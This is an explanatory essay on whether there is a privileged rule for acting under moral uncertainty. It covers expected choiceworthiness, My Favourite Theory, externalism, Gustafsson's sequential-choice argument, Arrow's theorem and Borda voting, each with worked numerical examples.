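# Is There a Privileged Way to Resolve Moral Uncertainty?

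## What is moral uncertainty, and what would a privileged way of resolving it be?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. Someone who wonders whether to pack an umbrella doesn't know whether it will rain, and a better forecast would settle the question. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat may also lack facts, such as how the farmer kept the animal, but she could learn all of them and still not know whether an animal's suffering counts as much as a human's, less, or not at all.

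This kind of doubt is common, and it should probably be more common. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give three reasons for it: ethics is hard, intelligent people who have thought about it for equally long disagree, and people tend to be overconfident. They cite psychological research in which participants who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run that experiment on moral beliefs, because we have no list of correct answers to check them against, so we can only infer from other topics that people are overconfident about ethics too. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, adds that many societies accepted slavery and the exposure of infants as ordinary, and that our descendants will probably find some of our convictions just as repugnant.

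### The terms of the problem

The agent has to choose even though she is unsure. She faces a set of options and has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Each credence is between 0 and 1, and her credences sum to 1 over the theories she considers. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strongly that theory supports choosing it. A metanormative rule (a "rule" for short) takes her credences and the options' choiceworthiness according to each theory, and returns a verdict on what to do.

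Suppose the diner has credence 0.6 in a theory on which animals do not matter morally and 0.4 in a theory on which eating them is a serious wrong. Under one rule, My Favourite Theory, she follows the theory in which she has the highest credence, so she may order the steak. A rule that also accounts for how serious the wrong would be may well lead her, with the same credences, to order something else.

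An agent's credences need not be exact numbers, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a rule should use the credences she actually has or those her evidence warrants. A "theory" may be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, or a single contested consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. So it is not obvious how many theories an agent has credence in, and the number affects what some rules recommend.

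### Which "ought" is at issue

A 1991 case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, separates two senses of "ought". Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

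In one sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. That would be best for John, and a fully informed doctor would do it. In another sense, she ought to prescribe A, even though it is the one drug she knows is not the best. The encyclopedia entry assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100), compared with 90 for A.

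The "fact-relative" ought depends on how things really are, the "belief-relative" ought depends on what the agent believes, and the closely related "evidence-relative" ought depends on what her evidence supports. Jill's ignorance is about drugs, but MacAskill and colleagues construct a parallel case in which the ignorance is moral. Another doctor, Susan, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with 100. If Susan splits the vial, each survives with 49. Susan is certain that she should maximise total welfare, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and the view that it has the same value as a human being's.

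If only human welfare counts, Anne should have the vial, since that yields 50, against 49 for splitting and 0 for treating Charlotte. If both count equally, Charlotte should have it, since that yields 100, against 98 for splitting and 50 for treating Anne. Splitting is therefore wrong on both views, but only slightly, while either of the other choices carries an even chance of a grave wrong. Most people will feel that Susan ought to split the vial. If "ought" had a single meaning, that conclusion would contradict both of the views she finds credible, and she would have to revise them. Nobody thinks she has to, so "ought" must have a second meaning.

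Philosophers disagree about what kind of "ought" a rule for moral uncertainty describes. MacAskill and his co-authors describe two candidates. One is a second-level moral "ought", which guides people who do not know what they ought to do at the first level. The other is a rational "ought", which concerns what it makes sense for a conscientious person to do given her beliefs. Such a person cares about acting rightly and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than small ones, and an option is "appropriate" when she would prefer no alternative to it. Tarsney adopts the rational reading and equates what an agent subjectively ought to do with what rationality requires of her. The choice between the two readings rarely changes a verdict about what to do, but it affects what could count as a proof that one rule is correct. Some philosophers deny that what a person ought to do, in any interesting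 sense, depends on her moral beliefs. If they are right, there is no rule to look for.

### What a theory's numbers mean

Rules differ in how much information they need from each theory, and not all theories provide the same amount. Suppose Alice has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal, spend it on bed nets that protect children against malaria, or split it equally between the two. The second column below shows the scores that a moral theory gives these options. The columns after it show other sets of numbers that would represent the theory equally well, depending on what kind of scale it uses.

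| Option | Score | Ordinal scale: any numbers in the same order | Interval scale: score × 1.8 + 32 | Ratio scale: score × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant meal | 10 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Half on each | 20 | 2 | 68 | 60 |
| All on bed nets | 40 | 3 | 104 | 120 |

On an ordinal scale, the scores give only a ranking. Nets rank above the split, and the split ranks above the meal. The numbers 1, 2 and 1,000 would show this just as well as 10, 20 and 40.

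On an interval scale, the ratios between differences are meaningful. Moving from the split to the nets is a gain of 20, twice the gain of 10 from the meal to the split. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number and adding a constant preserves this ratio, so the gains in the rescaled column are 36 and 18. That column uses the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same two days measure 68°F and 50°F. For the same reason, it is meaningless on an interval scale to call the nets four times as choiceworthy as the meal.

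A ratio scale makes that claim meaningful. Like the scales for length and weight, it has a zero point that isn't a convention, so one may multiply all the scores by the same positive number but not add to them. The nets score four times as much as the meal whether the scores are 40 and 10 or 120 and 30.

An ordinal theory only ranks options. A cardinal theory also gives meaning to the size of the differences between them, on an interval or a ratio scale. Utilitarianism in its usual form is cardinal, because it adds up welfare. Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy its basic principle and those that violate it, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it does not rate murder as ten times as wrong as lying. Some theories don't even give a complete ranking, because they hold that some options are neither better nor worse than others nor equally good. An agent may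 have credence in theories of all these kinds at once, and Tarsney treats this difficulty as a problem in its own right in *Vive la Différence?*.

### Why two cardinal theories may still be incomparable

Two cardinal theories cannot always be compared with each other, because an interval scale allows each theory's scores to be rescaled. Suppose that option X beats option Y by 10 points on one theory, and Y beats X by 4 on another. More seems to be at stake on the first theory. But we can multiply every score on the second theory by 5 without changing what it implies about which options are better or how the differences between them compare. Y then beats X by 20 on the second theory, so more now seems to be at stake there.

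A ratio scale does not help, because its true zero fixes where the scores start but not the size of the unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit convert into each other because both measure temperature and anyone can put both thermometers in the same melting ice. Utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing have no obvious shared reference point of this kind. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills one, it is therefore unclear whether the loss of four more lives, as utilitarians count it, is larger or smaller than the wrong of killing, as the absolutist counts it. According to the forum post *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, theories are comparable when there is a consistent and non-arbitrary "exchange rate" between their units.

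An intertheoretic comparison states how large a difference on one theory is relative to a difference on another. Some pairs of theories seem to permit such comparisons. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it seems natural to count a unit of welfare the same in both. How far this approach extends to other theories is disputed. This matters because maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the rule that averages the theories' scores weighted by credence, needs a common unit.

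### From the Jansenists to Lockhart

Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem long before analytic philosophers did. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a rigorous movement within the Church, held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents were more permissive, holding, for instance, that one might act if the principle allowing the act was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Pascal wrote on the Jansenist side, and Kant, as Tarsney notes, later favoured caution too. The question was then largely neglected until a handful of papers revived it in the 1970s and 1980s, several of them about abortion. James Hudson's "Subjectivization in Ethics" (1989) raised the difficulty of comparing values across theories. Edward Gracely, in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*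 (1996), argued that such comparisons are invalid in general and that one should simply follow the most defensible theory. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), which began the current debate, instead proposed a way of putting theories on one scale so that an agent could maximise expected value across them. In 2017, Tarsney reported that still no method of comparison had anything close to widespread support, even among philosophers who agreed that they needed one.

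### Three readings of "privileged"

One of the rival rules may be privileged despite lasting disagreement about them. A rule is privileged if every reasonable agent has to accept it over the others, without making an arbitrary choice. This idea can be made precise in at least three ways.

A rule might be privileged because it follows from conditions that no reasonable agent can reject. The model for this approach is expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. Its defenders start from a handful of requirements that seem modest. According to one of these, the sure-thing principle, if an agent ought to choose A supposing that an event she cannot influence happens, and also supposing that it does not, then she ought to choose A. From such requirements they prove that the permissible options are exactly those that maximise the expected value of some utility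 function. A similar proof for moral uncertainty would be very valuable, but it would bind only those who accept all its premises. Even the premises of expected utility theory are disputed, and people who think it reasonable to be especially averse to risk typically reject the sure-thing principle.

Deriving the rule from rationality alone, meaning coherence among an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices, would be more demanding. It would exclude any premise about what is fair to the theories, such as the idea that each deserves influence in proportion to its credence. Some verdicts do seem to follow from coherence alone. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value but also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is no worse on the first view and better on the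 second, so a conscientious Jane will order it whatever her exact credences. But if one of her theories also gave her a moral reason to choose the foie gras, such as a promise to her host, the theories would favour different dishes, and this simple kind of coherence would no longer determine which to order.

The standard might instead be freedom from arbitrary parameters, meaning those whose values could as well have been different. A rule that ignores theories below some minimum credence has such a parameter. So does a rule that rescales theories by a statistic taken over "all possible options", since someone must choose how to weight the regions of that infinite set. This standard can favour different rules from the other two. My Favourite Theory has no adjustable number, yet many philosophers reject it. Expected utility theory has its proof but still leaves a parameter open, because an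 outcome that is twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility. An agent can therefore satisfy every axiom whether cautious or bold about moral risk.

The privileged solution need not be a single formula for every case on any of these readings. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to "divide and conquer" by looking for the right rule separately for each kind of information the theories supply. The privileged solution would then be the whole set of rules, including those for agents whose theories supply different kinds of information.

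### Tests for a rule

Five tests recur in the arguments for and against particular rules.

- Pareto condition: if every theory the agent finds credible prefers A to B, the rule must not choose B over A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the verdict between two options must not depend on how the theories assess a third.
- Sensitivity to stakes: a 49% chance of committing an atrocity should be able to outweigh a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong.
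- Consistency over sequences of choices: decisions taken one at a time must not add up to a course that every credible theory ranks below an available alternative.
- No dependence on counting: the verdict must not change when somebody splits one theory into two near-identical versions, or one option into two trivial variants.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson uses the test of sequences to argue against the rule he had previously defended and several others that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. Some tests, however, favour one side of the debate. Anyone who agrees with Gracely that comparisons across theories are invalid will say that "atrocity" on one theory and "slightly wrong" on another have no common measure, and so will not accept sensitivity to stakes as a fair demand. There may also be no single rule that passes every test. Arrow's theorem, a result about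 voting, shows that some very plausible conditions on combining rankings cannot all be met at once.

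## Can an agent avoid combining moral theories altogether?

If every way of combining theories violates some plausible condition, an agent might prefer not to combine them. She could ignore her moral beliefs and try to do what is in fact right, pick one theory and follow it, or choose the option most likely to be right. None of these policies requires converting one theory's units into another's, which makes them attractive to anyone who doubts that such conversions are possible.

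### Externalism

Normative externalists hold that an agent's factual beliefs affect what she ought to do, but her moral beliefs don't. If a man gives a friend pills that he reasonably believes are painkillers, and they turn out to be rat poison, then in one sense he did what he ought to have done. But on this view, his credence in utilitarianism doesn't affect what he ought to do, which depends instead on which moral theory is true.

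Brian Weatherson argues for this view from the motives of good people, building on a distinction Michael Smith drew in 1994. A good person cares directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of her children. Someone else might care only about doing what is right, whatever that is, and look after her children for that reason. Smith called this second attitude a fetish, and an agent who hedges between moral theories seems to have it. Jane thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but she chose risotto over foie gras in case it does. She therefore seems to be moved by a wish to avoid wrongdoing rather than by concern for the goose. If that is a vice, good people don't need a rule for hedging.

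In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden defends a narrower version of the charge. He thinks it is fine to keep deliberating when in doubt, and objects only to hedging. He also credits Andrew Sepielli with pointing out that much moral doubt is about things good people care about directly, such as fairness and respect. This also seems to support hedging. Susan, who splits the vial between a woman and a chimpanzee, may do so because she cares about both patients. Even if hedging always came from a bad motive, that would not show that the hedged act was the wrong choice.

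Factual ignorance usually excuses people, which is one reason to want an "ought" that reflects it. We do not blame the man with the pills, for example. Elizabeth Harman denies that moral ignorance excuses in the same way. She considers protesters who shout at women outside abortion clinics, and assumes for the argument that abortion is permissible. Some of the protesters may have formed their beliefs with care, yet they still seem blameworthy for the distress they cause. Hedden adds that even if moral ignorance did excuse, this would not be enough to support an "ought" that reflects it. A brutal childhood may make a violent man less blameworthy, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

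Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, accepts part of this. He writes that it would be absurd to let a Nazi off because he was very confident in his moral view. He concludes that a rule should use what he calls epistemic probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone believes, instead of the agent's own confidence. The Nazi's confidence then would not excuse him. Harman's protesters are also sure of themselves, so they are an imperfect guide to people in doubt. Alexander Guerrero, whose work Sepielli describes, denies that blameless moral ignorance always excuses, but he still thinks doubt matters. On his principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", a person is blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status.

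Hedden also argues that moral truths, unlike many facts about pills, are accessible. If we can know the basic moral truths by reflection alone, every agent is in principle in a position to know them, so there is less need for an "ought" for those who don't. Sepielli replies that some of this knowledge may still be harder to reach than the rest. Similarly, people can discover mathematical truths without experiments, but they are reasonably unsure about many of them.

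### Hedden's case against comparisons

Hedden's main target is MEC, which he calls MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation". Suppose an agent is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether to maximise its total or its average. She can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but only by reducing average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, a gain of 6 billion x, while average happiness would fall by x/2. If she counts a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness as equal, the gain is 12 billion times the loss. MEC then favours the larger population unless her credence in the average view is more than 12 billion times her credence in the total view.

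That seems crazy, so she might multiply the average view's scores by some large number. Her choice of number fixes how large a population increase must be to outweigh a given fall in the average, and neither theory settles which number to choose. Hedden examines several proposals for fixing such exchange rates and rejects them all.

Some theories can't be put in the form MEC requires. For example, a theory might say that giving to charity is admirable but optional, so that saving the money is also permissible. If MEC scores giving above saving, it requires an agent who is certain of this theory to give, which contradicts the theory. If MEC scores the two equally, the slightest credence in a mild egoism that favours saving means that MEC requires saving, even for an agent who is almost certain that giving is admirable. Hedden concludes that the default position should be that there are no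 rules for acting under moral uncertainty.

The argument is strong against anyone who promises a complete formula that needs only credences and theories as inputs. It is weaker as an argument for externalism, because the failure of one rule, even the leading one, doesn't show that moral doubt is irrelevant. An analogy with factual risk doesn't show that it is relevant, either. Sepielli imagines an asteroid with a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though we would probably waste the money. He asks why moral risk should be different, but he also notes that extinction is far worse than losing a million dollars on every moral outlook we find plausible, whereas rival moral theories may share no such scale.

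Krister Bykvist's work suggests that one could also resist externalism by distinguishing a moral "ought" from a rational one. Hedden denies that moral beliefs affect what a person ought to do "in any moral sense of ought", but MacAskill and colleagues, including Bykvist, also describe a rational "ought". An externalist could be right about the moral "ought" and still leave open what it would be rational for a morally uncertain person to do.

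### The angel's gift

Externalism faces a further difficulty when an agent's factual beliefs depend on her moral ones. *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (Podgorski 2020) describes a case in which an angel brings Heloise a birthday present. The angel, who knows what is good and never lies, tells her that something very good will happen if she opens the box. She hears a squeal from inside that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Heloise has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are swapped. Theory A is in fact true.

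Heloise should open the box. If Theory A is true, the angel has brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it has brought a buzzip, so the outcome is good either way. But an externalist who maximises expected value ignores Heloise's doubt about value and applies the true theory, using her credence of 0.5 that the box holds each creature. Opening the box then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and leaving it shut has a value of 0. The externalist therefore advises Heloise to leave it shut, although she is certain that this is the worse option. The calculation would be the same if a devil had brought the box and promised her something very bad.

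The remedy is to work out the chances separately under each theory. If Theory A is true, the box certainly holds an azzip, and opening it is worth +1. If Theory B is true, the box certainly holds a buzzip, and opening it is again worth +1. Heloise needs no exchange rate between the theories, because opening the box is better on both. Podgorski argues that most existing rules for moral uncertainty also go wrong here but can adopt this remedy fairly easily. He thinks externalists cannot, because the remedy gives Heloise's moral credences a role in the decision.

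Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies for the externalist with a case about pies. A friend who plays a trick one time in ten offers you a pie. It is either delicious (+1) or full of exploding ink (−2), and its name doesn't tell you which. Eating it scores −0.5 if you treat the two as equally likely, but 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 once you include what you know about your friend. Heloise likewise knows that the angel is honest, and because this is a fact about the angel, an externalist can use it to advise her to open the box.

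This answers the original calculation, but the externalist now relies on Heloise's belief that opening the box will be good, which looks like a moral belief. Robinson acknowledges that externalists need to explain what they mean by calling moral uncertainty irrelevant. Her full defence also gives up the standard distinction between moral and factual uncertainty, which treats them as uncertainty about two kinds of fact.

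She discusses a related case from MacAskill and Ord that shows why the boundary matters. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. An externalist thinks only the first kind of doubt matters, so Sophie would have to work out which kind she has before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

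### Following one theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that an agent should follow the moral theory she finds most credible. It takes moral beliefs seriously, yet it escapes Hedden's argument about comparisons across theories, as he acknowledges, because it requires none. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014. It matches the behaviour of the many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. They also argued that, unlike many rivals, the rule is immune to value pumps, which are series of choices that each look right under a rule but together leave the agent worse off than when she started. If the favourite theory itself leads her into such a series, the fault lies with the theory rather than the rule.

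The usual objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Suppose a diner has credence 0.49 that animals have moral standing. The scores below come from an abstract example by Gustafsson.

| Option | Animals have no standing (0.51) | Animals have standing (0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 5 | 1 |
| Risotto | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory she orders the steak. Under MEC she orders the risotto, which scores 4, while the steak scores 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 1 = 3.04. MEC gives the more natural answer because the steak is slightly better on one view and much worse on the other, and her credences are almost equal.

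Gustafsson and Torpman reply that "slightly" and "much" have no meaning here. If we divide every score in the right-hand column by 10, the column still represents the same theory, but the steak now scores about 2.6 and the risotto about 2.2. Unless something fixes the units, the objection fails. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because the diner has to believe that a serious wrong to an animal is in no sense a larger matter than a slightly nicer dinner.

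### Counting theories

My Favourite Theory also depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose an agent can give a badly-off person 10 units of welfare or a well-off person 12. She has credence 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.7 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people. If prioritarianism counts as one theory, it is her favourite and she helps the badly-off person. But she is unsure how much extra weight to give the badly-off person.

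| Theory | Weight on the badly-off person's gain | Credence | Helping the badly-off person | Helping the well-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 0.30 | 10 | 12 |
| Mild prioritarianism | 1.5 | 0.25 | 15 | 12 |
| Moderate prioritarianism | 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 12 |
| Strong prioritarianism | 3 | 0.20 | 30 | 12 |

If these count as four theories, her favourite is utilitarianism, and she helps the well-off person. Her moral outlook has not changed, and she still has credence 0.7 that this choice is wrong.

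Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views are versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Mild and moderate prioritarianism fail this test as long as she might one day have to choose between 7 units for the badly-off person and 12 for the well-off one. The 7 units count as 10.5 on the mild view, which therefore favors the well-off person, and as 14 on the moderate view, which favors the badly-off one. So she has to count the two views as separate theories and follow utilitarianism.

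MacAskill has used a case of this kind against the proposal. Gustafsson replies that the objection may rest on either of two ideas. If the idea is that she should do what is most likely to be right, that is My Favourite Option, which is open to value pumps. If the idea is that the prioritarian versions belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that if the rule is biased against theories with an arbitrary parameter, such as the exact weight in prioritarianism, the bias may be deserved, because arbitrariness is a defect in a theory.

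The reply shows that the rule can be made precise, but what the agent should do today then depends, oddly, on whether she might someday face a quite different choice between 7 units and 12. Tarsney's variant combines theories wherever their content makes them comparable and then follows the most credible group. It handles the example better by reintroducing comparisons between theories.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

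Gustafsson abandoned My Favourite Theory in 2022 because of a problem that doesn't depend on comparing stakes across theories. An agent gives credence 0.5 to each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that somebody has just published a powerful new argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. After she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will rise to 0.6. She will then face one of two choices, depending on which theory the argument supports.

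| What she learns | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument supports T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| The argument supports T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| The argument supports T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| The argument supports T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory she goes up in either case, since her new favourite theory always assigns 5 to going up and 4 to going down. But before she reads the argument, the plan of always going up has a lower expected value on each theory than always going down. Her credence that T1 is true and the argument supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by her credence of 0.5 in T1 gives a 0.6 chance that the argument supports T1 if T1 is true. On T1, always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The figures on T2 are the same because the table is symmetrical.

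Following My Favourite Theory thus commits her to a plan that is worse than an available alternative according to both theories she finds credible. If her credence shifts by ε rather than 0.1, the plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. The argument compares 3.4 with 4 separately on each theory, so it doesn't depend on how units of T1 compare with units of T2.

It may seem strange that the choice she faces depends on which moral theory the new argument supports, so in a second version Gustafsson lets chance decide the choice, independently of the argument. Going down is now worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, with chance determining which. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up only when going up is worth 7 on her new favourite. With the same shift in credence, her plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared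 with 6 for always going down.

An agent could avoid the problem by forming a plan at the start and sticking to it, an approach called resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore new moral evidence when she came to choose, which is hardly conscientious, and that her plans would always be judged from one earlier moment that has no obvious authority.

MEC avoids the problem even with an arbitrary exchange rate, provided the rate stays fixed. If she counts one unit on T2 as worth ten on T1, she goes down when the argument supports T1 and up when it supports T2. This plan is worth 2.8 on T1, which is less than the 4 she would get by always going down, but it is worth 4.6 on T2. She has favoured T2 heavily, perhaps without good reason, but she hasn't chosen a plan that is worse on both theories.

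### Choosing the option most likely to be right

Unlike My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option has an agent add up, for each option, her credence in all the theories on which that option is permissible, and choose the option with the highest total. In the example about welfare, helping the badly-off person has a total of 0.7 and helping the well-off person 0.3, however finely she divides prioritarianism, so the problem of counting theories does not arise.

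The rule still takes no account of how serious an error would be, which is why Sepielli (2010) rejects it in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Jackson's case of the three drugs shows what is wrong with the analogous rule for factual uncertainty. A doctor who maximised her chance of being right would pass over the safe drug and gamble with the patient's life. In the moral version, Susan would have to give the whole vial to one patient. Nobody can defend that verdict by saying that her two theories share no scale, since both measure welfare in the same units.

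What the rule recommends also depends on how many options there are. Suppose Alice can spend her £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets for Malawi. She has credence 0.4 in a theory on which the meal is best and 0.6 in theories on which the nets are, so she buys the nets. Then she hears of a second charity, which sends nets to Kenya. She has credence 0.3 in a theory on which Kenya is very slightly better than Malawi, and 0.3 in one on which Malawi is very slightly better than Kenya. The meal is now the option most likely to be best, so she buys it, even though her credence that it is the worst of the three is 0.6. A candidate can win an election in the same way when two similar opponents split the vote.

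My Favourite Option also fails in Gustafsson's sequential case. After Alice or anyone else reads the new argument, going up has a 0.6 chance of being right at either choice, so the rule leads to the same inferior plan. The rule is also vulnerable to value pumps, because a majority of credence can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Is it enough to need no common scale?

Gustafsson's argument applies beyond these two rules. Without comparisons across theories, all we can say about an agent who has just read the new argument is that her theories disagree about two options and that she finds one theory slightly more credible. Gustafsson argues that he sees little else a conscientious person could do but follow the more credible one. If her choice also must not depend on options she can no longer reach, she goes up in both cases and ends up with the inferior plan. So doing without a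 common scale does not make a rule privileged, because it means giving up another condition that many reasonable agents will want to keep.

An agent could resist one step by holding that either option is permissible when theories conflict and nothing makes them comparable. She would then not have to go up, but she would still be allowed to go up every time, and she would get no guidance in the cases where she most wants it.

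Gustafsson ends by suggesting that MEC may still be our best approach even if its exchange rates are partly arbitrary, unless rationality requires us to be certain of a single moral theory. But if the rates are partly arbitrary, two reasonable agents with the same credences could set different rates and reach different verdicts, so MEC would still not be privileged.

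## What does it cost to combine theories by their rankings alone?

Nearly every moral theory ranks an agent's options, even if it doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. My Favourite Option uses only the top of each ranking, and My Favourite Theory uses only one theory's ranking. A rule could instead use every ranking in full and still need no exchange rate between theories. James Hudson said hedging was impossible for an agent whose theories share no unit of value. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, replied by comparing the agent's problem to an election, which combines people's rankings without measuring how strongly anyone feels.

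### Theories as voters

In this analogy the theories are the voters, the options are the candidates, and the agent's credence in a theory is the number of votes it has. MacAskill and colleagues liken this to the European Council, where a country's votes depend on its population. Political scientists value voting systems that give voters little reason to lie about their preferences to get a better result. That advantage is irrelevant here because theories cannot lie. How a system responds to changes in the number of votes matters more, because an agent's credences shift whenever she hears a good argument.

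In one of their examples, Jason, a sales manager, has to hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background and has the best qualifications. C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason is unsure whether compassion, qualifications or the benefit to society should guide him. The rankings below are theirs, but the credences are different.

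| View | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.40 | A | B | C |
| Qualifications | 0.35 | B | C | A |
| Benefit to society | 0.25 | C | A | B |

Suppose Jason compares the applicants two at a time. He has credence 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 that A is a better choice than B, 0.75 that B is better than C, and 0.60 that C is better than A. These majorities form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described as a possibility in the eighteenth century. Whomever Jason hires, he will think that a particular other applicant would probably have been a better choice.

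### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. To apply his theorem to moral uncertainty, we hold the agent's credences fixed and assume at least three options and a finite number of theories, two or more. Each theory ranks all the options, possibly with ties. A rule takes only these rankings and returns a single ranking of the options by how appropriate they are. All the rankings must be complete (they compare every pair of options) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Arrow's conditions are as follows.

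- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible combination of the theories' rankings.
- Pareto: if every theory ranks X above Y, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks X against Y depends only on how each theory ranks X against Y.
- No dictator: there is no theory whose strict preferences the rule always follows, whatever the other theories' rankings.

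No rule meets all four.

The proof starts with all the theories and narrows them down to one. A group of theories is decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever every theory in the group does. All the theories together are decisive, by the Pareto condition. Take any decisive group with more than one member and divide it into two parts, P and Q. Suppose P ranks the options A-B-C, Q ranks them B-C-A, and any theories outside the group rank them C-A-B, which is the pattern in Jason's case. P and Q both rank B above C, so the rule does too. If the rule also ranks A at least as high as B, then by transitivity it ranks A above C, and only P agrees with that. If it ranks B above A instead, only Q agrees. Either way, the rule follows one part on some pair of options even though every other theory disagrees.

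A part that can prevail on one pair of options can prevail on every pair. Suppose P prevails on A over C. Let P rank the options A-C-B, and let every other theory rank C above both A and B. The rule ranks A above C because P prevails there, and C above B because all the theories do, so it ranks A above B. We assumed nothing about how the other theories rank A against B, so by the independence condition the rule ranks A above B whenever P does. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes P decisive. We can then divide P in the same way. Because there are finitely many theories, we eventually reach a single decisive theory, which is a dictator.

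### Is a dictator objectionable here?

With fixed credences, My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Jason hires A because his favourite view, compassion, ranks A first, and he would follow that view however the others ranked the applicants. The rule meets Arrow's other three conditions, so its defenders could cite the theorem as support if dictatorship in this sense is acceptable.

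Much of what is wrong with political dictatorship doesn't apply to moral theories. A political dictator wrongs citizens by taking power they have a claim to share, but moral theories have no such claim, so Jason wrongs nobody by ignoring one. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) presents moral uncertainty as a problem for a single decision-maker, and so as a question about rationality rather than political philosophy. Anyone who prefers majority voting can also hardly object to dictators as such, because majority voting makes a dictator of any theory in which the agent has credence above 0.5, since the other theories can never outvote it.

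The better objection is that a dictatorship wastes information. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Julia, a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside the court is ready to riot if she acquits him, and the riot would kill several people. She could convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| View | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
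| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both lead Julia to convict. But she has credence 0.65 that this is the worst thing she could do, while a retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be best and is certain to be at least second best. The argument does not depend on how serious any wrong would be, so a defender cannot answer it by denying that the theories share a scale, as Gustafsson and Torpman did with the objection about the steak. The defender would have to hold that Julia should ignore everything below the top of her favourite ranking, and it is hard to see why she should.

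Arrow's theorem also gives no special support to the agent's favourite theory. A rule that always followed the view in which Jason has credence 0.25 would meet the same three conditions.

### The Borda rule

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting method that gives options points based on how voters rank them. Applied to moral theories, the method gives an option one point for every option a theory ranks below it. The agent multiplies each theory's points by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

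| Applicant | Compassion (0.40) | Qualifications (0.35) | Benefit to society (0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 0 points | 1 point | 1.05 |
| B | 1 point | 2 points | 0 points | 1.10 |
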